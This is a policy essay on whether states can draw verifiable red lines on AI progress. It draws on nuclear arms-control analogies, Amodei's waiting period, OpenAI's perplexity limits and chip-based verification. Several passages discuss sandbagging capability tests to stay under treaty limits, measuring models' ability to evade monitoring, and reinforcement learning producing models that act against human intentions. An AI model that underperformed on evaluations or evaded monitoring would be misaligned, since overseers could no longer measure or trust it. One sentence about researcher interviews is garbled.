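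Analysts measure how close a state is to a nuclear weapon by its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted to lengthen this from two or three months to at least a year. Among other limits, they capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. Slightly exceeding the enrichment cap would not in itself have been dangerous. The caps were useful because inspectors could check them, and because other governments would have months to respond if Iran broke them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, so the agreement's later failure is weak evidence about whether the limits were in the right place.

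Governments also judge the same activity differently depending on which country does it. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, although most of it is in Britain and France. The United States tolerates this because it trusts Japan and the inspectors. It would probably also treat a British AI laboratory and a Chinese one differently, even if both had reached the same stage. This weakens a red line, because a distrusted state cannot make itself safe by doing only what trusted states already do.

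### Salami slicing

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up and wades, going a little deeper each time his parents hesitate, until they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to be worth fighting over.

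For example, in 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5%. Pakistan exceeded that limit, but the United States needed its help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. From 1985, American law made most aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this until 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

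A hypothetical example shows how a government that is willing to wait can end up doing nothing. Suppose a rival needs 20 steps to finish a project, each step does the government 5 units of harm, and stopping the project would do the government 20 units of harm. Acting at the start is clearly worthwhile because it would prevent 100 units of harm. But each one-step delay adds only 5, and the government may have good reasons to wait, such as a war elsewhere or a negotiation. Once only four steps are left, acting would prevent just 20 units of harm, so the government would no longer gain by stopping the project.

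David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's assessment of MAIM, expects the same problem with AI. The speedup AI gives AI researchers will rise smoothly, so no single increase will clearly justify an attack. This can happen even if companies aren't trying to deceive anyone, because a model built to write better software for customers will usually be better at writing software for AI research too.

Schelling thought that limits hold best where there is a difference in kind. "No gas" is an easier rule to keep in wartime than "some gas", because nobody can agree how much "some" is. In AI research, the two limits of this sort are AI doing none of the work and AI doing all of it. The leading companies passed the first long ago, so only the second is left.

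### A product that outlives its factory

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The data centre used to train it may cover several city blocks.

A nuclear arsenal grows only as fast as its owner can make fissile material, and each bomb can be used only once. But anyone with a capable AI model's weights and enough chips can run more copies of it. A state could therefore cross a red line by stealing a model, without running a large project that its rivals might notice.

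Timing therefore matters more. An attack before training finishes can prevent the model from existing, at least temporarily, while a later attack has to reach every copy or enough of the computers that could run one. Even an attack during training may achieve little. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good version if something damages it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in such an exercise, but calls this a limited sample.

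Copying also makes it harder for a government to show that it has moved back behind a line. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and international inspectors then checked its records of how much highly enriched uranium it had made against what was left. A government that deleted a dangerous model could let inspectors watch, but it could not prove that nobody had kept another copy.

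The end of training is also an unclear line, because developers can make a trained model considerably more capable by training it further on particular skills or by building software around it that lets it plan and use tools. Even they cannot fully predict the results. A foreign government might correctly judge a model harmless, but that judgment could be out of date three months later.

### Intelligence recursion as the line

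MAIM's advocates would forbid the stage called the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that *Superintelligence Strategy* separates this "fully autonomous" research from today's AI-assisted work, so the line falls where people stop doing any of the research.

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Together they would do as much work as a million human researchers. A tenfold speed-up in AI progress is enough for the paper's argument, which does not assume a hundredfold or millionfold one, because it would fit a decade of progress into one year.

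The gap between a hundredfold and a tenfold speed-up is reasonable. Experiments take time to run, chips are scarce, and more researchers do not help much with either. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work at 100 times human pace, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (1 − s + s/100)

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up | Time for ten years of progress |
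| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.3 | 7.5 years |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years |
| 80% | 5 | 2 years |
| 90% | 9 | 13 months |
| 99% | 50 | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 100 | 5 weeks |

This model is crude because it treats research as one long task with no parallel work, but it shows why the recursion is both a sensible and an awkward place to draw the line. It is sensible because the speed-up rises most steeply near the end. Going from 25% to 50% saves two and a half years but leaves progress at only twice its original speed. Going from 90% to 99% makes progress more than five times faster.

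An outsider could hardly tell 90% automation from 99%, and the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy* needs only 91%. The other 9% could be time spent waiting for experiments, or it could be people reading results and choosing what to try next. In the second case, the laboratory would move just as fast without crossing the line, because its research would not be fully autonomous. A company that wanted to stay legal could keep a few people to approve each step.

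Whether this loophole matters depends on what a rival fears. A rival that fears domination is worried about speed, so a few human approvals won't reassure it. Human involvement can reassure a rival that fears an AI will escape control, provided the people involved understand and check the work. The recursion line therefore fits the fear of losing control better than the fear of domination.

### How close the leading companies are

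Most public figures on AI's role in building AI come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

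Research is further behind. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The difference fits what the researchers told Field and colleagues a year earlier. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

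Neither figure can be put directly into the formula above, because eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, and an AI that leads a piece of work may still need a lot of human help. But the figures show how quickly a line can go out of date. If a government had declared in 2024 that it would not tolerate a rival whose AI wrote most of a leading laboratory's code, Anthropic would have crossed that line by May 2026 in the course of ordinary business. One researcher in the interviews expected any fixed threshold to go out of date like this and look "pretty silly" afterwards.

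One forecaster said in an interview that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, and better drafting cannot remove this trade-off. A score on a particular test is precise, but a harmless system could pass the test and a dangerous one could fail it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well, but there is no agreement on how to recognize it. Another researcher noted that even ordinary programming tools improve themselves in a sense.

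The 25 interviewees split over whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, although 20 of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much research a company has automated. The sample was small and not random (182 researchers received invitations), so the exact proportions mean little. But the doubts about red lines are harder to dismiss because they came from people who took the danger seriously.

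A foreign government has less information than these researchers do. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" might be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company that expected sabotage would have a good reason to stop these releases.

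### Would there be time to respond?

MIRI's main objection to the recursion line is that it is drawn too late, which in nuclear terms means the breakout time is too short. When a laboratory puts fully automated researchers to work, rivals have reached the last possible moment to react. Abecassis thinks it plausible that the recursion would then go too fast for them to identify it and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". They describe Abecassis as worried that it would take days to weeks, though Abecassis gave no figure. They add that if the recursion proved too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider margins.

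A recursion may well take months, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because the project keeps improving while its rivals decide what to do. Suppose a rival takes three months to become confident that a recursion has begun and two more to agree on a response and carry it out. If the recursion takes four months, the response comes too late. If it takes twelve, the rival acts with seven months to spare, but at a tenfold speed-up the project has already made 50 months of progress. Some of that progress may have gone into protecting its computers, and the rival's plans for sabotage would be more than four years out of date.

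The short window also makes false alarms more likely because, as AI Frontiers warns, a government with signs of a breakthrough but no proof may feel that it cannot wait for better information. A slower recursion or an earlier line would ease the pressure.

Abecassis prefers earlier lines, for example at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because these are physical and other states can watch them. But a line that early would also delay useful AI, just as a ban on all enrichment would stop a country making its own reactor fuel. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed forbidding only the most dangerous stage, to avoid this delay. Whether states can measure computing power well enough to enforce such a limit is a separate question.

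A line based on hardware would also need regular revision. *Against racing to AGI* argues that any deterrence regime is likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. If work that now takes a very large data centre later takes an ordinary one, a limit that once covered every dangerous project will miss most of them.

Inspections would help with all of this, but Abecassis thinks MAIM's plan for getting them is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but without inspections they cannot see who has crossed it. The only way out Abecassis sees is to threaten other assets, which looks more like blackmail. That may be too pessimistic, since spies can supply some evidence before inspectors do. The circularity is a serious problem mainly if a project can hide its most important step, as a laboratory could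 by concealing its decision to let AI run its research.

### Can a vague line still deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" still govern behaviour, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard tax law, which avoids such words, as particularly fragile. They do think a line can be too vague, and give a threat triggered by "AGI" as an example. They propose starting with a loosely defined line and clarifying it through continuing talks. If talks failed, a state would use mild sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

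A vague limit can even deter salami slicing. If everyone knows that the limit is 90%, a state can safely go to 89%. Suppose instead that the limit could be anywhere between 50% and 100%, with every point equally likely, and a state at 50% is considering a move to 60%. The move has a one-in-five chance of crossing the limit. If the move is worth 5 and the penalty is 40, the expected penalty is 8, which is more than the move is worth, so the state stays where it is.

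A vague limit discourages a state from creeping forward only if the rival can see the move. If the rival would notice only one crossing in four, the expected loss drops to 2, and the state goes ahead.

The cyberattack example is a weak comparison because governments could disagree about whether a forbidden recursion had happened at all. A blackout would be obvious, even though Americans do not know exactly how large it would have to be to bring retaliation. An invasion of Taiwan would be obvious too, although the United States has long left open whether it would fight to defend the island. In both cases the uncertainty is mostly about the response.

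The comparison with law has a similar gap, because no court would settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing over whether a laboratory's research was fully autonomous. "Reasonable" works as a legal standard because courts decide what it means case by case, and people can learn from the decisions. Regular talks could partly take the place of courts, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence has often worked without exact definitions. But early sabotage is a poor substitute for a ruling, because the target has to work out that the damage was deliberate, who did it, and which of its many activities provoked it.

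A vague line is also harder to obey. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always somebody who has not heard of it. Every leader after Hiroshima understood what a nuclear attack was, but a laboratory director who had never heard of the recursion line could cross it by approving a more efficient way to run experiments.

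Where the line falls matters somewhat less if AI progress stays gradual, as Wildeford and Delaney think it may. The line would then be hardest to draw, but rivals would also have more time to catch up and less reason to attack. A sudden jump would be easier to recognize afterwards, but by then it might be too late to respond.

### A waiting period

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a different kind of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His suggested principles for laws on frontier AI include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI that builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. This is close to MAIM's recursion, and Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of it.

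Amodei accepts that the line is blurred. He calls the use of AI to improve AI "a broad spectrum of activities", much of it mundane, in a passage reprinted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Instead of defining the dangerous part, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

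A waiting period would be useful for deterrence because compliance would depend on dates. An inspector with access to a company's records could find out when it finished training a model and when it first used that model in research, without having to decide whether the research was 90% or 99% automated. The wait would also add something like breakout time, because a dangerous model would exist for two or three months before it could start work on the next one.

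The delay would be modest, however. In Lifland's modelling, a 60–90 day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Using a related model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Waits do not simply add up over many generations of models, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. The figures are medians or single results from uncertain models, but this reasoning is sound.

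Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Lifland is less critical and thinks practice with the technique has some value in itself.

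A company could also use salami slicing to get around a waiting period. The proposed rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release a series of small improvements to its own researchers, none of them significant enough to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates generously assume that every improvement counts. A rule that did count every improvement would be harder to evade, but companies adjust their models constantly, and each adjustment would need its own date and waiting period.

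Amodei also designed the proposal for American law, not for a bargain with China. In the same essay, he rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that the wait was meant to make an American lead safer for Americans. To serve as a red line between rivals, the wait would have to bind companies in both countries, and each government would need some way to see the other's dates. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as AI companies' employees, but neither government has yet offered that access to inspectors chosen by the other.

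## Can AI capability be counted and its military use told apart?

Under a waiting period, governments don't have to measure how capable a model is. A treaty that capped AI capability, or kept two countries level, would need a unit that both could measure and a way to tell whether a data centre was doing military work. Nuclear arms control managed the equivalent tasks well enough to be useful for about half a century.

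### What nuclear treaties count

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Twice a year each government sent the other a list of its missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. On some visits the inspectors chose a missile, their hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

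New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a successor. The counting had worked, but the treaty lapsed because relations between the United States and Russia had collapsed.

Some of the counting was deliberately rough. New START treated each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A rough count was good enough because the link between warheads and destruction is well understood and hardly changes. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a warhead eight times as powerful destroys about four times the area. If every permitted warhead had a yield of 100 kilotons, the whole arsenal would match the blast area of

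1,550 × 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 334

one-megaton warheads. McNamara's Pentagon expected 400 of those to kill 30% of the Soviet population. An arsenal of the permitted size could therefore come close to assured destruction if most of it got through, and hiding another 50 warheads would add only 3%.

Counting the wrong thing can defeat the purpose of a treaty. The first American–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, and their totals grew by thousands while the number of launchers barely changed. Later treaties counted warheads too.

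The IAEA instead counts material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 440 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium that Iran held in June 2025 contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

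Critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and the Nagasaki bomb used about 6. The 8-kilogram unit is also hard to apply at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure its output to within 1%, they could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. But a kilogram of plutonium is the same in every country, and nobody expects new bomb designs to make it ten times as dangerous within a year.

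### Chips and training computation

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power lines that satellites can see. Counting them gives a fair idea of how many copies of a model a country could run, but not of how good each copy would be. The quality of each copy corresponds to a warhead's yield, and it improves every year.

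Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, chips double in speed every two years, and better algorithms cut the computation required each year to a third of the previous year's. A limit of 50,000 chips would prevent the training now. Two years later, training an equally capable model would take about 5,600 chips, so the limit would allow about nine times as many as needed. A treaty could count computing power instead of chips, which would correct for faster hardware but not for better algorithms.

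Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different unit, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty limit of 10^26 would have allowed those models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that outsiders had assumed far more operations were used.

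Training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Since September 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models. Longer thinking explains only part of this difference, because reasoning models also get extra training, but the difference shows how much progress a limit on the older kind of training could miss.

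A company can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method known as distillation. Whoever built the stronger model has then done most of the computation. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released much smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. A state could stay well below a limit on training computation by training its models on a rival's output.

### Test scores

Tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability, so better algorithms and distillation would not get around a limit based on test scores. But developers can prepare their models for the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that it overestimates some models as a result, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) prepare more aggressively. It requires results on at least four benchmarks before it scores a model, and runs some evaluations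 itself.

Companies now want high test scores because customers read them, but under a treaty, a company close to a legal limit would want low ones. It could train a model to fail certain questions, or test it with less reasoning time than it would have in use. Inspectors would have to find abilities the company had hidden, which is harder than detecting that a model has memorized the answers.

Scores also lack a natural unit. Ten more points on an index may not represent the same gain in ability at the top of the scale as lower down, and neither gain translates into military power the way kilotons translate into blast area.

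### OpenAI's yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure taken from pretraining, the earlier stage of development in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that typically gives the right token a 40% chance scores about 0.92, and one that gives it a 50% chance scores about 0.69.

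In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from this one process. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One advantage of perplexity is that it can be measured the same way no matter how much of the research AI has done.

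OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to under 0.8 for its newest models. In an analysis of the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

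Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A fall from 0.80 to 0.69 would take five years at the old rate and less than nine months at the new one. Governments would therefore have little time to agree on a limit above that range.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a company proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". The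 post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which a deterrence regime would need to settle.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining curve and welcomed shared measures, but gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

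The first is that perplexity misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on its results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the numbers:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
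| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, summarizes Kaplan's other two objections, which concern how companies would respond. A developer could, with almost no effort, adjust its training so that the perplexity figure got worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

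The evidence for the first objection is hard to dispute because it comes from OpenAI's own models, but it may matter less in future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. All the models in the table come from the slow period. If pretraining is now driving progress again, perplexity is a better guide to capability than it was when o3 came out.

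Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. The study separated the effects of perplexity and release date in 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore cut the speed of progress by half at most, with a 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed of 35% to 75%. However, the developers of these models faced no such limit. Companies that had to stop improving their pretraining would move staff and computing to the later stages, so the remaining speed could be higher than estimated.

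A perplexity limit with no restriction on reinforcement learning has the same weakness as the 1972 missile agreement, which limited missiles but not warheads.

Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 120, but one company's software splits it into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, their averages per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second model would seem to be almost in Pachocki's danger zone despite being no better than the first. An inspector could fix this by testing both models on the same text and dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens.

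It is harder to stop companies from gaming a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but subtler versions probably exist, and finding them would require inspecting a company's training data and algorithms.

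They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. A country that broke the agreement, or stole the unused discoveries, could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay is useful and people can improve a flawed standard later. That argument is good for companies that trust the third party but weaker for two hostile governments, since the one that cheated first would gain the most from the unused algorithms.

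Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they depend more on judgement. Russian and American inspectors can count warheads without agreeing on what a warhead might be able to do next year.

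### Seeing too little or too much

An inspector who searches a company's training data for signs of gaming also learns how the company builds its models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's article *Dual Use Deception* (2023) treats this problem as the central difficulty in controlling dual-use technology. Inspectors need enough access to find violations, but too much access reveals secrets that their own government can exploit.

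The problem's severity depends on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and it determines how intrusive inspections need to be. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces, and it determines how much else inspectors would learn.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Let *d* be the chance of catching a violation without inspectors, and *m* the share of relevant activity that inspectors see. The chance of catching a violation is then *d* + (1 − *d*)*m*. If each government insists on at least 80%, inspectors must see

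m = (0.8 − d) / (1 − d)

Let full inspection reveal secrets worth *k*, so that the necessary inspections lose the state *km*. The agreement is worth 30 to each side.

| | Inspectors would learn little else (k = 20) | Inspectors would learn a lot (k = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use is easy to recognize (d = 0.75) | 4 | 20 |
| Military use is hard to recognize (d = 0.2) | 15 | 75 |

Three of the four losses are below 30, so an agreement is possible in those cases. In the bottom right corner, any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals so much that the loss outweighs the benefit of the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

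Missile silos and submarines are easy to recognize and have no civilian purpose. Enrichment plants are harder to classify, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But there are few such plants, and they are separate from most other industry, so inspectors can visit one without learning much about the rest of the country. Even these inspections can cause disputes over secrecy. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges to hide their design, and the IAEA had to negotiate for months over what its inspectors could see.

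Biology looks more like the dead zone. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and drug companies guard their methods closely. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence work.

Vaynman and Volpe also assembled a qualitative dataset covering modern weapons technologies and found strong support for the theory. However, researchers had to judge how distinguishable and how integrated each technology was, and they often already knew whether states had managed to control it. The chemical industry suggests that the dead zone is not absolute. It is central to many economies and makes weapons ingredients and ordinary products in similar plants, yet international inspectors have visited those plants since 1997. The Chemical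 Weapons Convention lets companies cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. Most of its members had also decided that they did not want chemical weapons, whereas few governments have decided that they do not want military AI.

In a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A model that finds faults in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's power grid, while running on the same chips in the same building. To check that the model is used only for the bank, inspectors could have to read the bank's data, the AI company's code and perhaps military plans.

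### A cartel to make military AI visible

Vaynman and Volpe propose making AI's military uses easier to recognize, so that inspectors need to see less, rather than limiting AI itself. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set common standards, such as watermarks that outsiders can verify, separate hardware for military systems, or particular safety protocols. In the model, raising *d* from 0.2 to 0.75 cuts the loss from inspections from 75 to 20, which makes an agreement possible.

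The cartel would have to benefit its members. Vaynman and Volpe think companies could charge governments more for systems that met the standards, keep their access to lucrative markets, and get government help with compliance. States would gain some insight into one another's military AI.

Collusion between rivals has a nuclear precedent. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on which sales should require safeguards. They could agree during the Cold War because both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states.

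The cartel is a more promising remedy for autonomous weapons than for a race to superintelligence. If a state marked the AI in its drones, other states could believe the marks if inspectors could check the drones. But a state that wanted to surprise its rivals would leave its most dangerous system unmarked and run it in a commercial data centre, so the marks would be useful only if members could also detect unmarked military systems or deny chips to whoever ran them. And the systems that MAIM is meant to stop are alarming because they are general. A superintelligence built to cure diseases would frighten other governments even if they could verify that no army owned it.

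### Watching the hardware

Others think states can avoid the dead zone when inspecting AI, because the most advanced work uses so much hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), whose many contributors include Miles Brundage, gives four reasons for focusing on hardware: large data centres are detectable, chips are countable, their owners can exclude others from using them, and very few companies make them. Brundage's proposal for agreed AI standards depends on auditors being able to use these features.

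Yonadav Shavit worked out one way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. While training a model, chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of its weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the record, repeating parts of the training to check that the record is genuine.
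4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint, so the fingerprint protects the model's secrets during an inspection, as covers do for warheads under New START. Repeating parts of the training reveals more, but it could be done in a secure facility that both governments supervise. Sampling also keeps inspections small. If a forbidden project ran on 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the project used.

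Later proposals, known as hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a tamper-resistant component next to each AI chip to block computation that broke an agreed rule. A simpler version would confirm where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. This could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chip was computing.

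Hardware-based verification would get out of the dead zone in a different way from the cartel. Military use would be as hard to recognize as before, but inspectors would learn less about everything else. If *k* fell from 100 to 20, the loss in the model would drop from 75 to 15.

The main doubt is whether a dangerous project has to be large. McCandlish's disclosure is bad news here. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. Ten thousand of them could complete 10^26 operations in

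10^26 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 10^4 = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or a little over nine months, while drawing perhaps 14 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres use more power than that, and newer chips would need less time. A state could plausibly hide such a site, especially if it already owned the chips when the monitoring began.

A research programme involves more than one training run, though. Developers try many experiments before they find a method worth using at full scale, and an intelligence recursion would mean running thousands of AI researchers and their experiments at once. Hardware monitoring is therefore more likely to catch an attempt to race far ahead through recursion than a secret attempt to copy an existing model. This fits MAIM fairly well, since its advocates mainly want to forbid the recursion.

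The two governments would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. A component that let foreigners check or block China's computing would openly do what those regulators feared the H20 could do secretly. China could fit its own component to chips made by Huawei, but the United States would then have to trust that component. Each side would probably need to inspect the other's design and test randomly chosen chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly use equipment that both sides have examined.

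## Does AI's place in the economy make restraint harder?

A limit on AI could fail even if it were easy to verify, because governments might lose too much by accepting it. Nuclear arms control seldom had this problem, because a country could give up the bomb and keep nuclear power, which was a modest part of the economy in most countries. AI is a larger part of the American economy, and the AI development that frightens rivals is harder to separate from commercial work.

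### What the nuclear bargain offered

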